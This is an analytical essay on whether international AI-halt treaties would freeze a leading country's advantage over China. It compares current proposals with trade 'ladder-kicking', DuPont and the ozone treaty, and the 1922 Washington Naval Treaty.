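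Who does the inspecting also matters. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in their own countries. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, with each side asked to accept the other's results. A government that wanted to stay ahead could judge its own models leniently. Inspections by an international body might reduce suspicion of such leniency, but Scholefield and colleagues say only that this "may be beneficial".

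Because the treaty has no rule for finished models, a leader could complete its strongest model just before the treaty began and keep it outside the system. The provisions also offer followers nothing for joining. The paper reviews possible incentives, such as a joint research laboratory, shared AI technology and trade rules that favor members, but the recommended treaty includes none of them. The ozone treaty, by contrast, gave developing countries extra time and money.

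### A pause nine years away

The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts the line much higher. In its scenario, countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as good as top human experts, and restart in 2040. A government that mainly wanted to keep its current lead would hardly choose a line that far off.

The pause could still freeze whatever ranking existed in 2035, and a lead of a few months might matter more then, because the models would be able to do experts' work. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If AI reached top-expert ability only in 2035, development would probably have slowed down first, and who led when the pause began would depend on how the two countries had shared that slowdown.

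Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues, who helped write the scenario, have since changed their minds about this order. In August they wrote that it may be good to start with domestic rules and expand them later. An American government that did this would slow its own companies before China had promised anything. That would make the rules harder to describe as a trick to freeze a rival, though Lifland and colleagues expect this approach to slow China as well.

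A pause from 2035 to 2040 would also have to last five years, while an agreement with equal shares lasts about 19 months in Gan's main example. If Gan's assumptions are even roughly right, the pause would be very unlikely to last until 2040 unless inspection became much cheaper.

### Who can end the halt

A temporary freeze harms a follower much less than a permanent one, so the rules for ending the freeze matter almost as much as where the line is set. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the freeze, including years of success on alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored AI project. Even then, either the United States or China could block lifting it.

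A country could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still use sabotage or military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. These terms make sense if a single dangerous project could kill everyone. They also mean that a follower that regretted signing would leave with less computing and chipmaking capacity than it had when it joined.

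*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight treaties and treaty systems on arms control and the environment and finds that none states the conditions under which its goal would be met and the treaty would end. They mostly say how an unhappy member may leave. For AI, Finke recommends that a halt have an initial term of five years, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. If governments couldn't agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could extend the halt for two years or end it.

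Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues unless both countries agree to change it, so whichever country prefers the current ranking can keep it in place. Finke's terms instead require agreement to extend the halt, so a follower that felt trapped could refuse. But the halt could then end while the danger remained. Finke also warns that companies expecting it to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race again.

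Some exit conditions are easier to abuse than others. Finke notes that someone might work to keep an agreement in place after safe development had become possible, which is the lock-in charge applied to the end of a halt. If restarting required a period without AI accidents, a party that wanted to prolong the halt could cause an accident. If it required a global project that included a particular country, that country could delay the restart by staying out. Expert panels are harder to sabotage in this way, but governments may not trust them, and Finke's own solution is to require governments to agree on the conditions later.

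Finke imagines the ceiling rising gradually rather than training restarting all at once. Suppose the ceiling in the index example starts at 90, with the leader's old model exempt at 100. The follower can climb from 80 to 90 and then, when the ceiling rises to 100, draw level before the leader is allowed to train anything better. A ceiling on computation would work only roughly like this, because the leader may know better methods, but raising it in steps would still narrow the gap, while a simultaneous restart would preserve it.

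Finke assumes that NATO members and China sign, and recommends letting a signatory withdraw on four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build, and it is meant to give signatories enough time to "stay ahead" of an outsider that has just acquired the necessary chips. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if there were no plausible outsider. There is a safety case for the clause, since the outsider would not be inspected, but it is openly meant to preserve the signatories' lead.

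### Threatening to throttle China

None of these drafts explains very well why China would sign if it expected to stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from that problem. It argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it "permanently in second place", so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Throttling means restricting trade that China needs, which for AI would most obviously be trade in chips and the machines that make them.

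The threat of chip controls works by making refusal worse for China. In the earlier example, if trade is unrestricted, China is 10 points behind after ten months if it refuses a shared speed limit and 20 behind if it accepts, so it has no competitive reason to agree. If Washington answers a refusal with chip controls, refusing leaves China 30 points behind, and accepting becomes the better choice.

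A conditional threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would impose the controls if China refused and lift or withhold them if China accepted. Amodei's September plan offers no such relief, because it keeps the chip controls whatever China does. Even for China, a conditional threat is better than that plan, because China could at least affect the result.

But the deal doesn't solve the problem that Goldstein and Salib begin with. China would accept it only to avoid falling further behind, and would still be in second place. If Beijing really won't accept that permanently, the deal also needs a way for China to catch up. The leader could wait, as in one of the models above, or the ceiling could rise in steps.

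Goldstein and Salib had suggested a more ambitious answer the year before. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that international collaboration was the rational American response. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that both governments back the world's best AI laboratory together. If that laboratory stayed ahead of all others, neither country would be second. Given this record, Goldstein and Salib are unlikely to want a pretext for keeping China down, but a government could still adopt the threat and leave out the cooperation.

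Washington's recent behavior makes the threat hard to believe. In *A Strategy of Extraction*, Bauerle Danzman (2026) describes the Trump administration haggling with Nvidia's chief executive over the government's share of revenue from chip sales to China. A government that sells permission to export chips may not be willing to cut them off for the sake of AI safety. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026), writes that the United States could either make deals with China or enforce its controls strictly, but considers something in between more likely.

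Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) writes that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. Even a break limited to semiconductors would harm American companies and allies, especially Taiwan. Narrower controls would cost less, but China has been preparing for them. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by September 2025, China's internet regulator had told Chinese companies more than once not to buy Nvidia's chips. Beijing can also make threats of its own, since American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales to China at the time as trade talks stalled.

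Chinese readers would probably take a new threat as proof of lock-in. In September, Qi quoted experts who thought that even American politicians who oppose a slowdown want to contain China, as those who support one do. The suspicion extends beyond chips. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 opinion article in Townhall, the writer describes telling someone in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

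The suspicion would be reasonable, because China couldn't tell from the threat whether the leader cared only about staying ahead. A leader that did would make the same threat, since it would stay ahead whether China accepted or refused.

An offer to remove existing controls would be more informative. The numbers in the example would be the same, but China is already under chip restrictions, so by accepting it would gain something instead of just avoiding a new punishment. The MIRI draft's presumption in favor of chip sales could become a firm promise to sell, with the chips going to inspected sites so that they didn't shorten the time needed to break the agreement. Washington would give up a tool it has used against China since 2022, which a leader interested only in its ranking would be reluctant to do. Beijing would still have to trust Washington not to bring the controls back once Chinese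 training had stopped, which would be hard after the reversals of 2025.

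## The ladder argument in trade, and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chinese critics who accuse AI front-runners of turning their lead into rules are repeating an old complaint about trade. The German economist Friedrich List made it against Britain in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). He wrote that anyone who reaches the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", so that others can't follow. Britain had built up its manufacturing behind tariffs and shipping restrictions, then recommended free trade to everyone else. Ladder-kicking now means forbidding others to use the methods that helped you get ahead.

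List had a stake in the argument because he wanted the German states to adopt a common trade policy toward foreigners. But he didn't oppose free trade in principle. He disagreed with Britain about when Germany should adopt it, because he thought protection would first prepare Germany to compete freely with more advanced nations.

### Britain, America and their tariffs

The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang revived the image in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002). He argues that Britain and the United States protected their industries more aggressively than almost any other country while they were catching up, and turned to free trade only once those industries led the world. They then pressed poorer countries to open their markets without first going through the same period of protection. Chang concludes that this pressure takes away the tools that made rich countries rich. He notes that income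 per person in developing countries grew by 3% a year from 1960 to 1980 but by only 1.5% over the next two decades, when the pressure increased.

A longer version of the argument, Foreign Policy In Focus' *Kicking Away the Ladder*, gives average tariffs on manufactured goods, in percent, from the historian Paul Bairoch:

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 45–55 | 35–45 |
| 1875 | 0 | 40–50 |
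| 1913 | 0 | 44 |
| 1925 | 5 | 37 |
| 1931 | No figure | 48 |
| 1950 | 23 | 14 |

Britain still had very high tariffs two generations after its Industrial Revolution began. It removed most of them between 1846 and the 1860s, and brought tariffs back on a large scale in 1932, after losing its lead in manufacturing. The United States began to promote free trade after the Second World War, when no other country could match its industry. Each country favored open markets when it was ahead and protection when it was behind, as List would have predicted.

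There is also some evidence that Britain meant to hold back rivals. Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against Britain's grain tariffs, complained that expensive food in Britain had helped factories grow in America and Germany. Some historians therefore see the repeal of those tariffs in 1846 partly as an attempt to keep other countries in farming. But repeal also made bread cheaper for British workers, so it could have been good policy even if Cobden hoped it would slow industry abroad.

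Chang objects to modern rules such as World Trade Organization limits on tariffs and subsidies, strict patent laws, and the conditions that rich countries and international lenders attach to their money. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, which let its chemical companies copy German ideas, and the Netherlands had none from 1869 to 1912. Chinese AI companies that Americans accuse of distillation are in much the same position as those Swiss firms.

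Leading countries also tried to keep their technology from spreading by restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Follower countries responded by spying on industry, smuggling machines and poaching workers. The leaders' restrictions resemble today's chip controls more closely than free trade does, because leaders could impose them without the followers' agreement.

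Japan's case is a closer parallel to a treaty limit on AI. Until 1911, unequal treaties with Western countries kept Japan's tariffs at 5% or less, so its government set up model factories and subsidized shipbuilding instead. By 1913, after the limit had ended, the average tariff on manufactured goods was 30%. The treaties took away one way of catching up but left others open. The MIRI draft treaty would leave a country that is behind in AI fewer ways to catch up, because it limits research.

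### Whether tariffs made them rich

Critics of Chang mostly accept that the tariffs were high but doubt that they caused the growth. In his review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the economic historian Douglas Irwin (2004) points out that the United States started with widespread literacy, secure property, widely distributed land and a large internal market. With those advantages it might have grown rich despite its tariffs. Irwin also cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that the United States overtook Britain mainly by raising productivity in services, which tariffs on manufactured goods did not protect.

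Irwin's other main objection is that Chang studied only countries that succeeded. If failed economies had equally high tariffs, the successes would be little evidence that tariffs helped. In *A Quantitative Failure*, Macdonald (2025) also objects that Chang's evidence is essentially qualitative.

Some of Chang's own figures also complicate his argument. Germany's average tariff on manufactured goods was only 4–6% in 1875 and 13% in 1913, and Chang agrees that tariffs mattered much less there than in Britain or America. He credits other government help, such as subsidies, technical education and strong protection for a few heavy industries. His explanation is plausible, but it makes the ladder harder to identify, because almost any active government would count as having used one.

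Chang (2007), in *Did you actually read the book?*, answers his critics in general, without naming Irwin. He argues that virtually every country that succeeded over two centuries departed from free-market orthodoxy in some way, so critics can't dismiss them all as exceptions. He says that protection is usually necessary for development but not sufficient. Shafaeddin's UN trade paper, *How Did Developed Countries Industrialize?*, likewise finds that the early industrial countries all went through a period of protection.

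This reply answers the charge that Chang picked a few convenient countries, but it only partly answers Irwin's. If protection is necessary but not sufficient for success, it should appear in every success and in many failures, so the failures don't refute Chang. But the same pattern would appear if nearly every country had tariffs and they made no difference. To distinguish the two explanations, one would have to estimate how the same countries would have grown without protection, which Irwin says Chang never attempts.

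The argument continued in letters to The New York Review of Books in 2009. The economist William Easterly had written that rich countries often protected farming rather than industry. Chang cited a study that he said showed most of them protected industry far more. Easterly replied that the study covered ten countries and that only Australia protected industry far more. Three others protected manufacturing somewhat more, two protected farming somewhat more, and four were tied or mixed. They also disagreed about growth after 1980, which looks better when China and India are included. Chang said neither country had ever embraced free-market policies, but Easterly said both had moved a long way toward them.

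Irwin also doubts that anyone has removed the ladder. An article of the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, lets governments protect selected industries to promote development, and many used such policies in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks many countries have since dropped them because the results were poor.

The doubt about whether tariffs helped matters much less for AI, because the leading laboratories clearly reached the frontier by training ever more capable models. A rule against such training would therefore take away a real ladder. The rule also has a different justification. Advocates of free trade told poor countries that it would make them richer, so if that was wrong, the countries had no other reason to follow the advice. An AI halt is meant to prevent a disaster, and it could do that even if it made every follower poorer.

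### When a firm wants a costly rule

Economists have analyzed the same suspicion about companies. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs". A company can profit from a rule that makes its own production more expensive if the rule hurts its competitors more.

Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of making each unit and $3 to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $2. The leader now earns $1 more per unit, while its rivals earn $1 less. The leader benefits even if its rivals stay in business, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as a company does when it cuts prices to ruin competitors. In a well-known case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, large American coal companies were accused of agreeing to high wages across the industry because their mechanized mines could afford them and smaller mines could not.

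Complying with a rule, even when that is expensive, is therefore not enough to show good faith. The burden the rule places on everyone else also matters. This reasoning underlies the charge of regulatory capture against AI companies that ask for licenses and audits.

The economist Bruce Yandle published his idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" in the same year. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. In 2023, Marc Andreessen used the phrase in an attack on AI executives, calling those who wanted regulation the bootleggers.

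Yandle's idea helps explain why some rules pass, but it can't show whether they are good. Bootleggers' support for a ban on Sunday liquor sales doesn't change whether Sunday drinking is harmful. Such support is a better reason to examine a law's details, such as its exemptions and timetable, than to reject its purpose.

### DuPont changes sides

The treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals had both moral and commercial backers. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, nontoxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. The American company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, was the largest producer. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put its share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

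In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also lobbied against restrictions while the science was uncertain. American regulators phased out most CFCs in spray cans anyway, while European governments mostly allowed them. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the American restrictions and were left with too many factories and low prices.

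This one-sided halt shifted business to competitors without stopping the danger, which helps explain why DuPont later insisted on a worldwide limit. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would only change which laboratory was ahead.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon called the ozone hole. The next year, two DuPont scientists modeled the growth of CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but said scientists could not determine how much growth was safe. It also said substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if governments or the market provided the incentive.

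European producers suspected that DuPont already had substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals. It had done some of the work. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and restarted the program in 1986, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

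But the suspicion seems to have been only partly right. DuPont had a head start, but it did not shut out the other large producers. It had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs remained legal, and in 1986 it still had no product ready to sell in volume. When DuPont announced in 1989 that it would start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, its British rival ICI was only several months behind.

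The substitutes were nevertheless commercially attractive. Producers expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. If a company sold only 40% of its old volume at five times the old price, its revenue would double, although its costs would rise too. Customers would hardly notice the increase, since the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Smaller producers would struggle to compete, because the substitutes required difficult engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. But DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs, because the substitutes wouldn't sell otherwise.

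Some observers thought that DuPont changed its mind because its CFC patents had expired, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this played no part. Fear of American regulation probably played a part. DuPont preferred an international compromise to stricter rules at home, and it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. A company using the danger to destroy its rivals would probably have wanted a faster transition.

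The treaty's opponents also had commercial interests. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, describes how European companies protecting their market shaped their governments' position. Benedick, who was the chief American negotiator and so hardly neutral, recalls finding an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Anyone who rejected the treaty because DuPont might profit from it would have been siding with companies that profited from delay.

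### A limit before the proof

The treaty, the Montreal Protocol, was ready for signature in September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. The scientific case was still incomplete. Benedick says that 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another 20 years at existing emission levels. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

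Proof came within months, when measurements over Antarctica linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter at high latitudes. These losses were larger than the models behind the treaty had predicted.

DuPont responded quickly to this evidence. On March 4, its chairman still wrote that science did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company. Less than three weeks later, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this, because the company had known since 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

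The ozone hole also shows why a limit may have to come before visible harm. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2, without apparent effect on ozone. Once chlorine rose above that level, ozone collapsed each spring. A government that waited for the first losses would have acted after chlorine had passed the threshold, and chlorine stays in the atmosphere for decades. This supports an early trigger where damage may be sudden and hard to reverse, though it doesn't establish that damage from AI would be.

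With hindsight, the 1987 treaty was too weak. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. DuPont had also come to support a phase-out, and in 1991 it urged the US government to speed up its timetable. DuPont sold substitutes, so it had a reason to emphasize the danger, but by then the danger was well established.

Companies' advice continued to follow their product plans. Many early substitutes were HCFCs, which still did some damage to ozone. DuPont invested in them and asked regulators to be patient, while ICI moved faster into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Falkner finds that American and European governments then nearly switched roles, with most Europeans arguing for tighter limits on HCFCs.

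DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress put a windfall tax on the profits CFC producers made from scarcity, and it restricted HCFCs. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so they bought no substitute. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind the treaty a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and recommend looking for more such coalitions. The tax shows that governments can take back part of the gain without weakening the limit on CFCs. A similar tax on the profits from a leader's exempted AI models would make a halt less attractive to a company that only wanted to sell those models without competition.

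### Time and money for poorer countries

The countries that used few CFCs had the best claim that the treaty kicked away a ladder. Industrial countries had consumed more than 80% of the chemicals, and poorer ones were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution.

The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to make cuts. In the meantime, they could increase their use to 0.3 kilograms per person a year. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* cites an estimate that they used 0.2 kilograms in 1987, so they could increase their use by half. But the allowance was far below what rich countries used. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that one delegate at the London meeting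 complained that developing countries had to accept a level 70% below that of developed ones.

China and India did not join the ban at first. Both had invested heavily in CFC technology, and substitutes were expensive. According to Talbot, a common CFC refrigerant cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, while HFC-134a was projected to cost $3 a pound in 1994. Staying out gave China and India leverage, because together they had more than a third of the world's people and could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

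In London, rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs of compliance through a new Multilateral Fund. Its budget was $160 million for 1991–1993 and $510 million for the next three years, and its budgets through 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Britain offered at least $9 million for the first period, or $15 million if other large consumers joined, which rewarded the holdouts for signing. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

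Access to technology was harder to settle. Delegates in London warned against letting a few companies make "exorbitant profits" from protecting the environment, and one developing country wanted the technology for free. Rich countries promised to make access easier but refused to force companies to license their patents. DuPont and the other large producers therefore kept their advantage, and small producers in poorer countries lost the most.

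The treaty thus did more to protect followers' growth than their chance of becoming industry leaders. A fund like this might persuade countries that mainly want to use AI, but China wants to build it. Extra time to comply would be worth more to China, but it is riskier to give with AI than it was with CFCs. CFC damage added up slowly across many countries, so the atmosphere could tolerate ten more years of modest use by poor ones, whereas a single badly controlled AI might be enough for a disaster.

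### What the leader gives up

Britain gave up little by adopting free trade, because its manufacturers no longer needed tariffs and it could keep improving its machines. DuPont gave up an old product that earned little and expected to replace it with a more profitable one. In a common halt, an AI leader would give up more than either did, because it would have to stop the work that put it ahead and would get no new product to sell.

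In the index example, suppose the leader could hold the follower to 3 points a month by restricting chips, while still gaining 5. After ten months the leader would be at 150 and the follower at 110. Under the common halt at 110, the leader would be 40 points lower, and its lead would stay at 20 instead of growing to 40. A leader that cared only about its rank, and could slow its rivals without stopping, would choose the restrictions over the halt.

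The ladder argument therefore fits chip controls and limits on distillation much better than it fits a shared halt. It still applies to a halt if the leader expects its lead to shrink no matter what restrictions it imposes.

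## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to a halt much like the one critics fear in AI. They stopped building battleships and fixed their fleets near their existing strength, which kept Japan's fleet smaller than the other two. France and Italy also signed, with lower limits. The treaty lasted almost 15 years. Japanese officers disagreed from the start about whether it was a good bargain or a way to hold Japan down.

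### Hughes's plan

The First World War had left Britain short of money, while the United States and Japan were building large new fleets. On November 12, 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington with a plan to end the naval arms race at once. For at least ten years, none of the three countries would start building new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships). They would also scrap the ones they were already building and many older ones. The Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons.

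Hughes said that no country should have to make such sacrifices alone. He also rejected anything like pacing, arguing that "if competition continues, its regulation is impracticable". The text of the plan, in Harding and Hughes' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), gives these tonnages for scrapping:

| | New ships | Older ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
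| Britain | 171,500 | 411,875 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 289,100 | 159,828 | 448,928 |

Some of the new American ships were 60 to 80% complete, while Japan had only collected materials for two of its seven. Japan would also drop eight more ships that it had planned but not started.

The plan left the United States with 18 capital ships, Britain with 22 and Japan with 10. Each country could replace aging ships up to a ceiling, which The Spectator (1921) reported as 500,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The treaty of February 6, 1922, raised the ceilings to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, keeping the ratio at 5:5:3.

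### Who was ahead

Britain had the largest fleet afloat, at about 1,016,000 tons, compared with 728,000 for the United States and 460,000 for Japan. These totals include the finished ships that each country would keep and the older ones it would scrap. The British figure is somewhat too high because Britain had already scrapped some of the ships on the list. If all three had completed their new ships and scrapped nothing, the United States would have led with 1,346,000 tons, followed by Britain with 1,188,000 and Japan with 749,000.

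The United States could also best afford to keep building. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints an estimate that Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy and the United States less than a tenth. The Japanese figure probably includes the army, since *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) puts all arms spending at 47.8% of Japan's government budget in 1920. Even so, Japan was under far more financial strain than the United States.

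Britain was a leader that expected to fall behind. Equal ceilings ended its lead but also stopped the United States from overtaking it. The United States gave up the chance to be first and got equality with Britain without having to finish its ships.

### The Mutsu and the unfinished ships

Hughes said he had taken the ratio from the navies' existing strength. But he counted unfinished ships in proportion to their completion, so a half-built battleship counted as half its tonnage. In a November telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that this made the true ratio between the American and Japanese fleets "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", and he presented 10 to 6 as generous.

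Japan wanted 10 to 7. The tonnages in Hughes's plan show how much depended on the counting rule:

| Ships counted | Japan's tonnage as a share of America's |
|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the Mutsu | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the Mutsu | 68% |
| All ships, with unfinished ones at full size | 56% |
| All ships, with unfinished ones in proportion to progress | Nearer 50% than 60%, according to Hughes |

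The Mutsu was a new Japanese battleship, one of the most powerful in the world. Hughes's plan listed it for scrapping as a ship under construction. Japan insisted it was finished, and the Japanese public was strongly attached to it. Counting it as finished brought Japan close to the 70% it wanted.

In December the three countries compromised. Japan kept the Mutsu and agreed to scrap an older battleship, the Settsu. In return, under the final text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States could complete two more ships of the West Virginia class, after which it would scrap two older ones. Britain could build two new ships and would scrap four. These exchanges raised the ceilings by 5%.

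Japan got its ship, but its tonnage relative to the United States was slightly lower than under the original plan. Once the Americans had completed their two ships, Japan would have 301,320 tons to their 525,850, or 57%. Under the original plan, the United States and Japan would each have had one battleship with 16-inch guns and Britain none. Under the treaty, the United States ended up with three, and Japan and Britain with two each. An AI treaty could face the same problem with a model whose training was nearly complete when the halt began. Exempting it could lead every other party to ask for an exemption too.

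### Discounting the American sacrifice

The United States offered to scrap the most tonnage, and Hughes pointed out that it had already spent more than $330 million on the new ships. But that money was gone whether or not it finished the ships. By scrapping them, the United States gave up the chance to get 15 modern ships for only the remaining cost.

How much that chance was worth depends on whether Congress would have paid for the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes a country tired of war and in a sharp economic downturn. Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress against the naval buildup. Many of the ships would quite possibly never have been completed.

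A fair measure of each country's sacrifice excludes ships it would not have finished anyway. If Congress had a 50% chance of funding the new American ships, their 618,000 tons count as 309,000, slightly more than Japan's 289,100 tons of new ships. If the chance was below 47%, the United States gave up less new tonnage than Japan, assuming Japan would have completed all of its new ships. But Japan was also short of money. If both countries were equally likely to finish their ships, the American sacrifice was more than twice as large.

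The older ships should be discounted more heavily, because many were obsolete and would soon have been scrapped anyway. This affects Britain most, since older ships made up 71% of the tonnage it was to scrap.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding wanted a proposal "sufficiently drastic" to prove his honesty and to win over Congress if other countries refused. If they did, he told Hughes, "it's a race!" A refusal might therefore have persuaded Congress to pay for ships it would otherwise have abandoned. So the discount should be based on what Congress would have done after a failed conference, which is harder to guess than its mood in 1921.

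Doubts about Congress also affect the ratio. Hughes's method gave the United States credit for partly built ships that it might never have completed. The less likely it was to complete them, the less it sacrificed by scrapping them and the less it deserved the credit. This supports the Japanese complaint better than the size of the American fleet does. (Anthropic's six-week training delay is also a sacrifice of uncertain size, since outsiders can't know when training would otherwise have begun.)

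### Two admirals named Kato

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, decided almost immediately to accept the American plan in principle. He thought Japan's security depended on avoiding war with the United States and that Japan couldn't afford a naval race. Oh quotes him as saying in December 1921 that Japan was having "the greatest financial difficulties" completing its own program and could not cope with further American expansion. Kato added that only the United States could lend Japan money. He also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

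The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, disagreed about the offer with its head, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, who was not related to him. Sadao Asada describes their dispute in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Kato Kanji held that a sovereign nation was entitled to a fleet as large as anyone's, so 70% was already a concession. He believed the United States wanted to freeze the status quo and replace Japan's supremacy in the Far East with its own "hegemony", and he called the result an "unequal treaty". Kato Tomosaburo cabled Tokyo that the idea of British and American coercion was "a fantasy". On the day Japan accepted 60%, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that his war with America had begun.

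His objection also had a military basis. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% stronger than the defending one. The American fleet would be only 43% stronger if Japan had 70% of America's tonnage, but 67% stronger if Japan had 60%. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that the US Navy had reached much the same conclusion, which was why the American delegation insisted on 60%. Hughes's claim that he had merely measured existing strength was therefore incomplete at best. Even Kato Tomosaburo admitted that Kato Kanji's position was "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense".

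Japanese politicians also noticed the problem. The Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* reported that in January 1922 Viscount Kato, an opposition leader and the third Kato in the dispute, said the United States had no need to insist on 10 to 6 if it didn't intend aggression. The US Navy had two oceans to defend, but the margin that protected both coasts would also have allowed an attack on Japan.

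### The ban on new Pacific bases

In return for accepting 60%, Kato Tomosaburo proposed and won a ban on new naval bases and fortifications in much of the Pacific, which became Article XIX. The United States could no longer strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, though it could in Hawaii. Britain could not fortify Hong Kong further, but the ban did not cover Singapore. Japan accepted the same restriction on several of its outlying islands.

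The ratio kept Japan behind in battleships, but the ban limited what the United States could do with its lead, because the American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting close to Japan without strong bases nearby. The National Interest concludes that the trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Asada judges that the treaty made it infeasible for either navy to attack across the ocean.

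This American concession was also smaller than it looks, because Congress would probably not have funded the bases the navy wanted. But Japan couldn't count on that, and the treaty gave it a promise. A leader can therefore give a follower something valuable while giving up little itself. The concession is poor evidence of American generosity, but it still gave Japan a good reason to sign.

### From battleships to cruisers

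Hughes had also wanted to limit smaller warships. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate totals for submarines. The conference agreed on neither set of limits, partly because Britain refused to limit its cruisers while other countries could build submarines freely. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser, but not the number a country could build.

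Competition soon moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan built powerful cruisers and large submarines, which its planners expected to wear down an American fleet before the main battle. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers, mainly because Britain and the United States quarrelled. Hall (1982) concludes in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* that the eventual breakdown showed the weakness of limits that didn't cover every region and type of ship.

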